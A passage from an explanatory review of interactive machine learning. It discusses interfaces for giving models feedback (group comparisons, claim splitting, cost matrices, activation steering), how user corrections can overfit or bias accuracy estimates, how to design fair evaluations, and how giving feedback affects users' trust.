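The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both would leave it at 0.73, so a comparison shows which clip is better but not whether either is good. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can teach a robot the wrong behaviour. An untrained robot mostly falls over. If the user only ever indicates that standing is better than lying on the ground, the robot will learn to stand still, even though every answer was correct. To teach it to walk, the user also has to make less obvious comparisons, such as preferring crawling forward to lying still.

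### Comparing groups of movements

In the standard method, the software chooses each pair of clips, and the user may have to judge hundreds of pairs. Kompatscher and colleagues cite earlier work that needed more than 700 comparisons to teach a robot to walk forward. Their own interface lets the user compare whole groups of clips.

A ring-shaped chart groups the robot's movements by similarity, with smaller groups nested inside larger ones. Clicking on a group opens its clips, and the user can remove any that don't belong before choosing between two groups. Coloured lines on the chart show earlier choices. Grey lines suggest new comparisons where the predictions of three separately trained reward models differ.

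The software converts each choice between groups into pairs. If one group has six clips and the other has four, it creates six pairs, enough for every clip to appear at least once. Using all 24 possible pairs would get more data from the same click, but when the researchers tried this, the robots often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

The researchers used the interface to teach a one-legged robot a double backflip in 34 minutes, using 1,032 preferences. They then asked ten people who used reinforcement learning in their work to train the same robot to move to the right. Each person spent 21 minutes giving feedback with the group interface and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs, in an order that varied between participants.

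| Average result | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reward earned by the trained robot | 648 | 1043 |
| Preferences that contradicted the simulator's reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |

Participants produced 86.7% more preferences with the group interface, which led to the better robot in seven of the ten sessions. This measure of success was strong because the researchers scored the robots' behaviour with the simulator's own reward formula for the task.

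Seven wins out of ten are still weak evidence. If the two interfaces were equally good, the group interface would win at least seven times in ten with a probability of

$$\frac{120+45+10+1}{1024} \approx 0.17$$

or about one in six. The average also depends heavily on one robot that earned more than 2,500. Without it, the average for groups would be at most about 880. Luck in training matters too: when a simulated user trained this robot five times with pairs, the rewards had a standard deviation of 471. Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim statistical significance for the difference in reward.

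Eight of the ten participants already knew about learning from human feedback, and all ten had at least a year's experience with reinforcement learning. Even so, after half an hour of training on the two tools, they rated the group interface harder to use. A dance teacher or a physiotherapist could judge the clips equally well but might struggle more with the chart. The results justify testing group comparison with such people, but they don't show that it would help them.

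The paper's headline figure, a 69% improvement over pairwise comparison, comes from simulated users. The simulated user of the group interface chose what to compare by looking at the true rewards, which a real user can't see. It also supplied more preferences, an average of 690 compared with 400 for pairwise comparison. With the same number of preferences, the group interface still scored higher, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

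### Comparing long answers

People can compare two short clips almost at a glance, but to compare two long texts, they have to read both and remember what each said. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that uses a language model to split two chatbot answers into short claims. The interface fades claims that seem less relevant to the question and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. The full texts remain available.

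The researchers recruited 160 people online, nearly all of whom had used ChatGPT. Each person saw five pairs of answers in the new interface and five in a plain one, and judged which answer in each pair was more helpful. Their choices matched those in an existing dataset of human preferences 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% with the plain one, a difference of about one match in every 21 judgements. Judgements took 18 seconds longer on average with the new interface.

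The extra time may be worthwhile. Guessing would produce a match half the time. The plain interface beats that rate by 11.6 percentage points, and the new interface beats it by 16.3. If errors were independent, one judgement at the higher rate would carry about as much information as two at the lower rate. But Shi and colleagues did not train a model on the judgements, so the benefit to a chatbot is unknown. A match shows only that two groups of people agreed, and both may have preferred a wrong answer.

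The researchers removed questions that required professional knowledge, so the study doesn't show how the interface would work for a doctor comparing medical answers. They also say the interface doesn't suit judgements of tone, style or coherence. One participant warned that someone who reads only the claims could miss the overall impression of the text. A user may also skip a false claim that the software has faded as unimportant.

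Ranking several answers at once is another way to get more feedback from each reading. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes how people who helped to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine answers at a time. Four answers give six pairs to compare, and nine give 36. Pairs from the same ranking are correlated, because one misjudged answer can affect several of them, so the developers trained on all the pairs from a ranking together to reduce overfitting.

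### Choosing which mistakes to reduce

Some users don't know the right answer for a particular case but know which kind of mistake does more harm. A nurse may be unsure whether a patient is at high risk of complications but certain that missing a high-risk patient is worse than a false alarm.

Kapoor, Lee and colleagues (2010), in *Interactive Optimization for Steering Machine Classification*, built a tool called ManiMatrix that lets users express such priorities by clicking on a confusion matrix. Each cell has an up arrow and a down arrow, which ask for one more or one fewer case in that cell. The software translates the clicks into costs and then gives each case the label j with the lowest expected cost:

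$$\text{Risk}_j = \sum_i p_i \cdot \text{Cost}_{ij}$$

Here p is the probability that the case belongs to class i, and the cost is the penalty for labelling it j when i is correct. Suppose the model gives a patient a 20% chance of being high-risk. If both mistakes have a cost of 1, the expected cost is 0.2 for the label "low risk" and 0.8 for "high risk", so the software chooses "low risk". If missing a high-risk patient has a cost of 5 instead, the expected cost of "low risk" rises to 1.0, which is more than 0.8, so the software chooses "high risk".

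The patient's probability is still 20%, because the user has changed only how the software uses the model's predictions. With two classes, catching more high-risk patients this way cannot reduce the number of false alarms and may increase it. If the nurse finds both the missed patients and the false alarms unacceptable, the model needs better data or features.

After each click, ManiMatrix searches for costs that change the chosen cell by exactly one case while changing the others as little as possible. Users can also lock a cell to favor changes in a particular direction. If the software can't find suitable costs, it notifies the user.

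Sixteen people tried ManiMatrix and a version in which they typed the misclassification costs into a table. They took 103.7 seconds per task with ManiMatrix and 141.8 with the table. They got closer to the goals set by the researchers with ManiMatrix, with an average gain of 14.4% against 9.7%. All 16 had worked on at least one machine-learning project. The table would probably have been harder for someone who had never heard of a misclassification cost, but the study didn't test this.

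To fill the matrix, the software classified each training item with a model trained on all the others, much as in the wine study. But participants watched this matrix while adjusting the costs, using an average of 88 operations per task, and the researchers measured the gain with the same matrix. A single click may move the boundary between classes just far enough to change how one item is classified, which is little evidence of how the model will classify new items. Kapoor and colleagues expected the changes to carry over to new data but did not check this on a separate test set.

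### Turning priorities into a choice of model

A user may also care more about some cases than others. *BEAMES* (Das, Cashman and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that trains many models to predict a number, such as the price of a house, and lets the user steer the search for a good one. The user moves sliders to show which houses and features matter most, and the software retrains every model to minimise

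$$\sum_i v_i\,(\hat{y}_i-y_i)^2$$

Here y is the true price, ŷ is the predicted price and v is the weight the user gave the house. The weight works like c in the formula for retraining on labels. The user can also "like" a model, which makes the software try more models of the same type with similar settings. An estate agent could do this without knowing what any of the settings mean.

Das and colleagues illustrate the tool with an invented estate agent and report no user study. The agent finds models that fit the training houses almost perfectly but do badly on some test houses. The agent then changes the weights, discards some training houses and builds new models until the test predictions look good. The agent is effectively using the test set as a development set. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the interface has no explicit protection against overfitting.

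Das, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QUESTO*, let users combine several priorities when choosing a classifier. A user can mark cases that the model must get right, or say that two cases belong in different classes without naming either class. The software scores each candidate model from 0 to 1 on every priority and ranks the candidates by a weighted sum:

$$O = \omega_1 s_1 + \omega_2 s_2 + \dots$$

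Each s is a score and each ω is its weight. Suppose model A gets 90% of all cases right but only 50% of those the user marked as critical, while model B gets 84% and 90% right, respectively. If overall accuracy has a weight of 0.9 and accuracy on the critical cases has a weight of 0.1, A scores 0.86 and B scores 0.846. With equal weights, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.87.

Sixteen students with basic knowledge of Python and machine learning were faster with QUESTO than when they wrote the priorities in code. An automatic search that ignored the users' priorities found more accurate models than QUESTO did, but QUESTO's models better satisfied the priorities, on a score that the researchers had defined themselves. QUESTO's higher score is unsurprising, since only QUESTO's search used the priorities. Satisfying them can reduce accuracy, so a user should see both the accuracy and the priority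 score before choosing a model.

QUESTO protects against overfitting better than BEAMES does by using a different part of the test data in each round and keeping a final set for checking the exported model. But it doesn't warn users when they contradict themselves, and some participants marked cases as good examples and later told the software to ignore them. Participants often couldn't tell which of their actions had made a model better or worse.

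### Turning parts of a network up or down

A user can sometimes change a network's output through activation steering, which adjusts the network's internal activity without retraining it or altering its weights. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text.

Their tool uses a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split a picture's embedding into components that people can often interpret, such as "woman" or "written text". Each component has an activation a, which is its strength in the picture. The tool ranks the components by

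$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

where y is the model's score for an answer. If a component has an activation of 3 and raising it by a tiny amount raises the score twice as much, R is 6. This estimates how far the score would fall if the component were absent, but the estimate can be wrong because the effect may change as the activation falls. The user can test it with a slider that sets m between −1 and 1:

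$$a_j' = a_j(1+m_j)$$

Setting m to −1 removes the component, and setting it to 1 doubles its activation. The tool then recalculates the answer.

Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers used the tool to correct two kinds of error. In the first task, writing on the picture misled the model. In the second, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards lower-status occupations. Seven of the eight had never used activation steering before, but all of them corrected both errors, in an average of 2.1 attempts on the first task and 1.5 on the second.

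One participant corrected the writing error in four attempts without recognising that writing was the problem or finding the component responsible. This is encouraging for people who can see that an output is wrong but can't explain why. But it also shows that a corrected output doesn't prove the user has found the cause. Participants could see the right answer, and one reached it by turning up components related to bananas and cities until the model answered "Banana" and "Berlin". The model remained just as easy to mislead with writing, and the same settings could push it towards "banana" in other pictures.

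Labarta and colleagues did not test whether a fix for one picture worked on others, so each correction in the study covered a single output. Three participants raised this problem themselves, and another suggested showing a score for the effect on the whole model, so that users could decide whether a local fix was worth making. A tool could compute a simple score by applying the same slider settings to new pictures with misleading writing and to ordinary pictures, then counting how many answers improved and how many got worse.

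Because every participant succeeded, the study can't show whether the tool is good or mediocre, a problem known as a ceiling effect. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge this and note that both errors had visible causes. Although the participants were experts, only one understood how the slider worked. Non-experts might still manage by trial and error, but the study didn't include any.

### What to use without a right answer

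| What the user can tell | Suitable feedback | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two results is better | A choice between pairs | Differences the user can see |
| Which kinds of movement look better | A choice between groups | Time to learn the display |
| Which long factual answer is more helpful | A comparison of claims | A look at the full texts |
| Which mistake does more harm | Costs for each mistake | Labelled data and reliable probabilities |
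| Which cases matter most | Weights, or a choice among models | Labelled data and fresh test cases |
| That an output is wrong, but not why | Controls on components | Access to the network and other cases to check |

Users who set priorities don't have to supply the correct answers themselves, but the data must already include them. ManiMatrix can count missed high-risk patients only if the data record who was at high risk. A clinic without such records can't use the tool, even if its priorities are clear.

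Comparisons don't need recorded answers, but the user has to be able to see which result is better. That is reasonable to expect for a backflip, but much less so for two estimates of a patient's risk of diabetes, since a nurse may not be able to tell which is closer until years later. The interface Shi describes for comparing pairs of robot clips includes a "can't tell" option. A medical tool would need one even more, because a forced guess would train the reward model as strongly as a well-founded choice.

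## Testing whether corrections improved the model

A score or map that guides a user's corrections is poor evidence of how well the model will do on new cases. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) measured both the progress users could see and the model's progress on new cases in the same experiment.

### Fifty-six words and two scores

The 25 participants were students and researchers who had taken a machine-learning course or built models. Each worked on a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The model learned from 400 reviews and used about 6,460 words and short phrases as features. The software picked the 56 features that best separated the two classes and showed these features to participants one at a time.

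For each word, the software trained one model that used it and one that didn't, then tested both on a development set of 100 reviews. The participant saw the two scores and some examples of the word in use, then judged whether the word was relevant. If the participant judged it irrelevant, the software removed it from the model before showing the next word.

The score was F1, as in the EluciDebug study. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the reviews labelled positive by the model that really are positive, and recall, the share of all the positive reviews that the model finds:

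$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is lower than their ordinary average (here 0.75) when the two differ.

After all 56 decisions, the researchers also tested each model on 2,500 reviews that had played no part in the session.

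| Average F1 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development set, which participants could see | 0.767 | 0.807 | +0.040 |
| Test set, which they could not | 0.774 | 0.763 | −0.011 |

On a development set of 100 reviews, a rise of 0.04 is roughly four more correct answers. Removing a word can easily add one or two correct answers by chance, and each participant had 56 chances to keep such a change.

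Participants often departed from the score. On average, it favoured removing 25.8 words and they removed 28.3, but only 14.2 words were in both groups. Their choices matched the score on about 30 of the 56 words, which was apparently still enough to overfit. Test scores also rose and fell during the session for participants who finished with a better model, and the researchers found nothing that set those participants apart.

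Wu and colleagues report that the fall on the test set was not statistically significant. Their 95% interval for the average change includes zero, and a test based on the ranks of the changes gives a p-value of 0.23. However, the average and spread they print don't fit that interval. With an average of −0.011 and a standard deviation of 0.019 across 25 people, the interval should be about

$$-0.011 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.019}{\sqrt{25}} \approx -0.018 \text{ to } -0.004$$

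which excludes zero. For the interval to reach zero, the standard deviation would have to be at least 0.028. A few people with large losses could explain the result of the rank test, but not the interval. The average agrees with the two test scores in the table, so the mistake is probably in the spread or the interval. In either case, the participants did not improve the model on new reviews, and the only doubt is whether they made it slightly worse.

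### Crowd workers and 97,200 simulated runs

All the participants knew some machine learning, but a separate experiment suggests that non-experts would have judged the words similarly. Wu and colleagues asked 100 crowd workers to judge 56 words from film reviews, using the same display with invented scores. Some of the scores contradicted common sense. For example, the display showed a score of 52 if the model used the word "amazing" and 94 if it didn't.

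A word's usual sentiment influenced the workers' decisions about three times as strongly as the score did, and the ratio was nearly the same for the practitioners. Both groups took longer when the word's sentiment and the score conflicted. But no model learned from the workers' answers, so the experiment shows how non-experts decide but not how their decisions would affect a model.

The researchers then wrote programs to make such decisions automatically. Each program followed the score alone, the strength of the word alone, or a mixture based on the practitioners' choices. The researchers ran every combination of these three rules with three kinds of change, three datasets, three amounts of data, three algorithms and four strengths of regularisation 100 times, for a total of 97,200 runs. Each run continued until the program had rejected 1,000 changes in a row, so stopping too early can't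 explain the results.

None of the three rules changed the average test score significantly. The kind of change made no clear difference either. In one kind, the program took the most badly misclassified document and kept altering the features until the model got it right, much as many people do with a glaring mistake. This didn't reliably help with other documents.

The effect of the corrections depended on the amount of data. With 500 labelled items, divided between training and development, they helped slightly. With 1,000 they had no significant effect, and with 5,000 they made the model worse. The corrections also helped under extremely strong regularisation, but those models were poor both before and after.

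Wu and colleagues tested only the choice of words and phrases for sorting texts, and they do not conclude that interactive machine learning fails. Their participants had no stake in the model and saw no explanation of how it worked, and the software applied every decision in full. The researchers suggest that software should treat a user's decision as uncertain evidence, and that people's time may be better spent checking training data and analysing errors.

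### When a few words help

Earlier research had found that people's judgements about which words were relevant helped a model greatly when it had only a handful of labels. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) asked people which words would help identify a topic. A program then replayed their answers during active learning, offering ten words after each document. It multiplied the count of each relevant word by ten so that the classifier would rely on that word more.

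| F1 by topic | 7 documents | 7 documents and words | 22 documents | 22 documents and words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.58 |

A person knows at once that "hurricane" matters for news about Hurricane Mitch, but a classifier trained on seven documents has little evidence of this. The advantage can shrink quickly as labels accumulate. For cars and motorcycles, it fell from 0.25 with seven documents to 0.02 with 22. This fits the simulations by Wu and colleagues, in which changes helped only when data were scarce.

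People also judged the words without seeing any score, so they could not tailor their judgments to improve it. One participant with no background in finance often confused news about earnings with news about acquisitions, but still picked out 14 of the 20 most useful words. A non-expert may therefore know which words matter for a topic without being able to label documents reliably.

### Counting the same evidence twice

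Users can cause overfitting even when they see no score, if the display shows what the model has learned. Suppose "blue" happens to appear mostly in favourable reviews in a small training set, so the software lists it as an important word. A user with no strong opinion thinks of a reason why it might matter and confirms it. The software then counts the confirmation as new evidence, although all the evidence came from the same few reviews.

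Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, call this double use of data. Their remedy is to estimate how much the user has added to what the display showed. The software shows the probability m that a word is relevant, and the user answers with a probability u. If the user has combined the display with their own knowledge correctly, the strength of that knowledge is

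$$\frac{u/(1-u)}{m/(1-m)}$$

The ratio of the odds in the user's answer to the odds on the display measures what the user has added. If the software shows a probability of 0.8 and the user answers 0.8, both odds are 4 to 1. The ratio is 1, so the user has added nothing and the probability stays at 0.8. Software that treated the answer as independent evidence would multiply the two odds to get 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, so the user would make the model more confident just by agreeing with it.

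A user's answer provides more evidence when it disagrees with the displayed estimate. In the study by Daee and colleagues, the model gave "recommend" a 0.16 probability of being relevant, while users who saw this figure gave it 0.74 on average. The formula converts this into evidence of about 15 to 1 in favor of relevance, compared with less than 3 to 1 if the users' answer were taken at face value.

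The study had 48 participants, all university students and researchers, and the analysis covered 45 of them. Participants used sliders to rate how likely each of 70 words was to help predict the star rating in a review of a kitchen product. The sliders started at zero for 23 people and at the model's own estimates for the other 22. The researchers trained the model on 500 reviews and tested it on another 4,649. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better.

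| Starting position of sliders | No feedback | Feedback as given | Feedback after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.835 | 1.749 | – |
| Model's estimate | 1.835 | 1.744 | 1.705 |

Feedback improved predictions in both groups, and the remedy improved them further for all 22 people it applied to. The gains are modest. Taking square roots gives a typical error of 1.35 stars without feedback and 1.31 with the remedy. All the results come from one division of the reviews into training and test sets, so they show that the gain was consistent across people, but not that it would appear with different training data.

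These participants improved a model by judging words, while those in the film-review study did not. Two differences may explain this. These participants used sliders to express degrees of belief, which the software weighed against the data instead of applying outright. They also saw no accuracy score.

The remedy assumes that people take the display into account, but ten of the 22 said they hadn't considered it much. If someone ignores the display and independently gives the same answer as the model, the software discards real agreement. This seems to have happened. People who never saw the model's estimates gave answers that correlated with them at 0.33, presumably because both were right about some words. For people who did see the estimates, the correlation was 0.46, and the remedy reduced it to about zero. It probably removed some of the users' own knowledge along with the display's influence.

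### Accuracy on cases the user chose

Some tools have no separate development set and estimate accuracy from the items the user has labelled. This works if the items are a random sample, but users and active-learning algorithms don't choose them at random.

Suppose 90% of the items in a collection are clear cases, of which the model gets 95% right. The other 10% are borderline, and it gets 55% of those right. Its accuracy on the whole collection is

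$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.55 = 0.91$$

The same model can score differently on labelled sets chosen in different ways. An algorithm that looks for uncertain items might produce a set that is half borderline, and the model would score only 0.75 on it. A user who picked typical examples from the middle of each cluster on a map might label only clear cases, and the model would score 0.95.

*Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification* (Levonian, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured this bias on Amazon reviews. A program simulated the user, labelling ten reviews at a time, up to 200. The software estimated F1 by cross-validation, training on most of the labelled reviews, testing on the rest, and repeating until every labelled review had been used for testing. The researchers compared this estimate with the model's F1 on 10,000 other reviews.

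Random selection gave the least biased estimates. When the algorithm picked uncertain reviews, the estimated F1 after 200 labels was more than 0.1 too low on three of the four tasks. Yet these models were the best, so a user who trusted the display could have given up on a good model. For recognising reviews of books, the true F1 was 0.91 with uncertain reviews and 0.83 with random ones.

The estimate can also be too high, as it was for reviews of films and television programmes, which made up only about 6% of the reviews. Searching for relevant reviews with keywords also inflated the early estimates on both tasks that involved product categories. But starting with a search raised the film and television model's true F1 from 0.67 to 0.72, so a user's choices can improve a model even when they make the estimate of its performance less accurate.

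One solution is to include two randomly chosen reviews in every batch of ten and calculate the score from those alone. This reduced the bias, but 200 labels leave only 40 to test on. At an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. Levonian and colleagues advise against showing users a live score if it is likely to be wrong.

Statistical methods can sometimes correct for uneven selection when the software's probability of picking each item is known. Sporring points out that this doesn't work for corrections people choose to make, because showing someone an image doesn't reveal how likely they were to notice and mark an error. The model therefore needs to be tested on cases that nobody chose.

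### Setting up the test

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether nurses can improve a model that flags patients at high risk of complications. Before the nurses make any corrections, the testers should write down which patients the model is for, what counts as a right answer, which score they will use to judge the result and how large a gain would be worthwhile. Otherwise, they could pick whichever score happened to rise. Sporring would also have them specify the unit of effort, the actions users may take and the computing resources for training.

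For the hospital, the right answer is what later happened to the patient. For a personal photograph search, it is the user's own judgement, which the user should give without seeing the model's answer. Because people's concepts can shift as they work, it would be sensible to ask the user to label some of the test photographs before and after the session. If the two sets differ, the testers can report the model's score against each.

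The test set should be a random sample of the patients the model is for, with no patient in both the training and test data. Neither the nurses nor the developers should see test scores until the end. The wine and diabetes studies reported no accuracy on such a set, and *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (2025) measured its gains of 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points from human guidance on validation data already used during training. If the nurses need to see their progress, they should have a separate development set. Developers who save several versions of the model must also use the development set to choose between them, because a test set used for that choice no longer gives an independent measure of the chosen version's accuracy.

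In *Closing the Loop*, Settles (2011) followed much of this procedure to test DUALIST, a tool that lets people label words as well as documents. Five members of the research group each worked on three collections of texts. They had six minutes with the full tool, six with active learning on documents alone and six with randomly chosen documents. The test set was a fixed tenth of each collection, and nobody could see the accuracy during the session.

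Labelling both words and documents gave clearly better results in 13 of the 15 trials. In one of the other two, 71% of a user's word labels belonged to a single category, which biased the model towards that category. The tests compared the three methods fairly, but the five participants were colleagues from a machine-learning group, who are not typical users.

The software should also log what each person saw, which version of the model produced it, every correction, undo and skipped case, and how long each step took. In the DUALIST study's log, labelling a word took 3.2 seconds on average and labelling a document took 10.8. People mostly labelled words for the first three minutes and then moved on to documents, perhaps because they had run out of obvious words.

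A log can't show whether a user approved of a case they left alone. Suppose the nurses correct 10% of the predictions they see, and only ever correct real errors. Then

$$0.10 = \text{share of predictions that are wrong} \times \text{share of errors the nurses correct}$$

Someone else has to check a random sample of the predictions that the nurses didn't correct, because a 10% correction rate could mean that the model is wrong 10% of the time and the nurses catch every error, or that it is wrong 20% of the time and they catch half.

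### Choosing what to compare

A higher test score after a session doesn't prove that the nurses' knowledge was responsible. Each of these comparisons tests another explanation.

| Compare the nurses' model with | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A model retrained without corrections | Retraining alone changed the score |
| A model corrected automatically | Software could have done the same without the nurses |
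| A model with random corrections of the same number and kind | Any disturbance of this kind would have helped |
| A model trained on extra labels that took the nurses the same time | Ordinary labelling would have been a better use of their time |

Retraining alone can change many predictions, because some algorithms start from random numbers. The automatic version should use the same information as the people, such as the class labels in the wine study. Random corrections should match the real ones as closely as possible, so if a nurse removes 12 patient records, the software should remove 12 at random.

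Comparisons at equal effort should measure effort as time, including the time people spend reading, waiting and undoing mistakes. Kompatscher and colleagues gave both of their interfaces 21 minutes, but many studies count labels or clicks instead. Others time only the end of the work and so leave out the slower start. The study of medical scans, for example, timed only the last ten hearts.

The choice of unit can reverse a result. Raghavan and colleagues compared models by the number of labelled documents, but a user who also judges words does more work. In their study, people took 14.3 seconds to label a document and 2.8 to label a word. With ten words after each of seven documents, the total is

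$$7 \times 14.3 + 70 \times 2.8 \approx 296 \text{ seconds}$$

In that time, a person could label about 21 documents, so the fair comparison in their table is between seven labeled documents with judged words and about 22 labeled documents without them. The 22 documents alone gave the higher F1 on four of the five topics. On the fifth, Hurricane Mitch, judging words gave an F1 of 0.60, against 0.08 without them. The time estimate assumes that the user judges all ten words every time, so it may overstate the extra work. But the comparison suggests that judging words is worth a user's time mainly when relevant documents are rare.

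Comparisons between types of feedback can be hard to interpret when the amounts differ. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) used four types of feedback to improve two models that write code for user interfaces. Each type produced a different number of critiques, and the paper acknowledges that differences in the results may reflect quantity as well as type.

### Simulated and real users

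Simulated users are useful for testing many conditions, since no team could recruit enough people for 97,200 sessions. They can also show whether an update rule works when every correction is right, and a rule that fails this test is not worth trying with nurses.

Simulated users tend to make a tool look better than it is. Sporring describes RClicks, a study that collected 475,544 real clicks from people marking objects in images. A simulation based on those clicks needed about 5% to 29% more clicks than the usual simulation to reach an accurate outline. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier user study in which word labels from ordinary users helped less than ideal labels. Some algorithms did worse with the users' labels than other algorithms did with none.

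Researchers can replay corrections recorded from real people to compare two ways of learning from them. The recordings include people's mistakes, and the experiment can be repeated many times. But people respond to what is on the screen, so if a new version of the tool shows different cases or a different explanation, researchers need new sessions to learn what people would do with it.

The final test should use several real people from the group that will use the tool, because one skilled nurse could produce a good result with a poor tool. Each nurse's corrected model counts as one result, so testing ten nurses' models on the same 500 patients gives ten measured gains, not 5,000 independent observations. Testers should assign nurses to conditions at random, or vary the order of conditions if each nurse tries more than one.

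### Reading a result from 500 patients

Suppose one nurse's corrections raise the model's accuracy on 500 test patients from 80% to 82%, or from 400 correct predictions to 410. To judge whether this gain could be due to chance, the testers need to know how many predictions changed. In this example, 30 wrong predictions became right and 20 right ones became wrong.

The other 450 predictions were right both times or wrong both times, so they don't help to tell the two models apart. If the corrections made no real difference, each of the 50 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The usual test divides the gap between the two counts by its typical size under chance:

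$$z = \frac{30-20}{\sqrt{30+20}} = \frac{10}{7.07} \approx 1.4$$

By convention, a result is statistically significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance about 5% of the time, so a z of 1.4 is not significant. Fifty coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 30 to 20 about one time in five. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about −0.8 to 4.8 percentage points, so the corrections may have helped a lot, a little or not at all.

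The same two-point gain would have been much stronger evidence if 11 predictions had become right and only one had become wrong, because z would then be 10/√12, or about 2.9. Reports of a gain should therefore include both counts. At the rates in the original example, z would reach 1.96 with about 960 patients, and an 80% chance of a significant result would require about 2,000.

Even a significant z would show only that this nurse's model is better than the original on patients like these, not that another nurse could improve the model too.

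The testers should also break the changes down by subgroup. Suppose 450 of the patients came from a city hospital and 50 from a rural clinic.

| Patients | Became right | Became wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| City hospital (450) | 29 | 10 | +4.2 points |
| Rural clinic (50) | 1 | 10 | −18 points |
| All (500) | 30 | 20 | +2 points |

The inconclusive total combined opposite results from the two sites. At the city hospital, z is 19/√39, or about 3.0, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. At the rural clinic, z is −9/√11, or about −2.7, which is strong evidence of harm even with only 50 patients. The nurse may have removed records that looked wrong by city standards but were normal at the clinic.

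Before seeing the results, testers should name the subgroups they will check, because checking many will turn up some differences by chance. A surprising result in a subgroup they had not planned to check needs confirming on new patients. In this example, if the testers had planned to compare the two sites, the hospital could adopt the corrected model for its own patients and keep the original at the clinic.

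## How giving feedback changes users' trust

Giving corrections can change how good a model seems to users even when the model hasn't changed. Users also can't notice a small improvement by watching the model work. Suppose nurses' corrections raise a hospital model's accuracy from 80% to 82%. Among the next 30 patients, the model will get 24.6 right on average instead of 24, but chance differences in which patients arrive typically move the count by about two. Testing the model on hundreds of patients is more reliable than asking the nurses whether it has improved, though it is slower.

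### Users who thought they had improved a model

In *Digging into User Control*, Smith-Renner, Kumar and colleagues (2020) compared users' impressions with a calculated score. Their analysis covers 95 crowd workers who used a topic model, which sorts documents into themes and shows each theme as a list of words and documents. Participants spent about half an hour reorganising about 9,000 tweets complaining about airlines. They made changes such as removing words and merging themes, and the software recalculated the model after each change.

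Almost all participants (98%) thought the final model was better than the first one, but coherence rose for only 42% of them. Coherence is high when a topic's main words tend to appear together in Wikipedia.

Most participants may still have been right about the improvement they reported. Coherence doesn't take into account the documents in a topic and weights every topic equally, so someone who perfected the two topics they needed could end up with a lower score. But when nearly everyone reports an improvement, a developer can't use those reports to tell which sessions helped.

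Users' satisfaction and trust are poor measures of whether their feedback works. *The Illusion of Control* reports that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 762 people in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, a fake slider raised satisfaction only slightly, and only among those who used it. In a study comparing manual and automatic edits to diabetes data, people who reached higher accuracy did not trust the system significantly more.

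### Correcting boxes around faces

Correcting a model can also make it seem worse. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 crowd workers three rounds of 30 photographs with boxes marking faces. Participants believed that software had detected the faces, but the researchers had prepared the boxes and put errors in 18 of the 90 photographs.

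About half the participants only judged whether the software had marked each photograph correctly. The others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told this group that the software would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. In each group, the software's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest.

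People who corrected the boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less than people who only checked the photographs, with no sign that this depended on whether accuracy rose or fell. Both effects were modest. Generalised eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers associated with whether they corrected the boxes, was 0.035 for estimated accuracy and 0.049 for trust. The trust result implies that a random person who only checked the photographs would trust the system more than a random person who corrected the boxes about 62% of the time.

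Participants noticed when accuracy changed by 20 percentage points. Their ratings of how the system had changed depended strongly on whether accuracy had risen or fallen (0.405), and correcting boxes did not significantly affect these ratings. But most corrections change accuracy by far less than 20 points.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error makes it more memorable, since photographs the software got wrong took more work than those it got right, which needed only a click. However, the study didn't isolate this effect, because the people who drew boxes also expected the software to learn and may have held it to a higher standard.

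### Three follow-up experiments

The same researchers separated these two explanations in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. In the first experiment, some participants corrected boxes and others only judged the photographs. Half of each group heard that the software would learn from their answers, and the other half heard that the answers would go to researchers.

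The second and third experiments used passages from history and computer science textbooks. A classifier labeled each passage by subject and highlighted the five words that had influenced it most. One group gave no feedback, a second corrected the classifier's choice of subject, and a third also rewrote the list of words. The order of the passages was the same for everyone in the second experiment and varied in the third. In all three experiments, none of the models learned from feedback, and accuracy was 80% in every round.

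| | Faces | Passages, fixed order | Passages, varied order |
|---|---|---|---|
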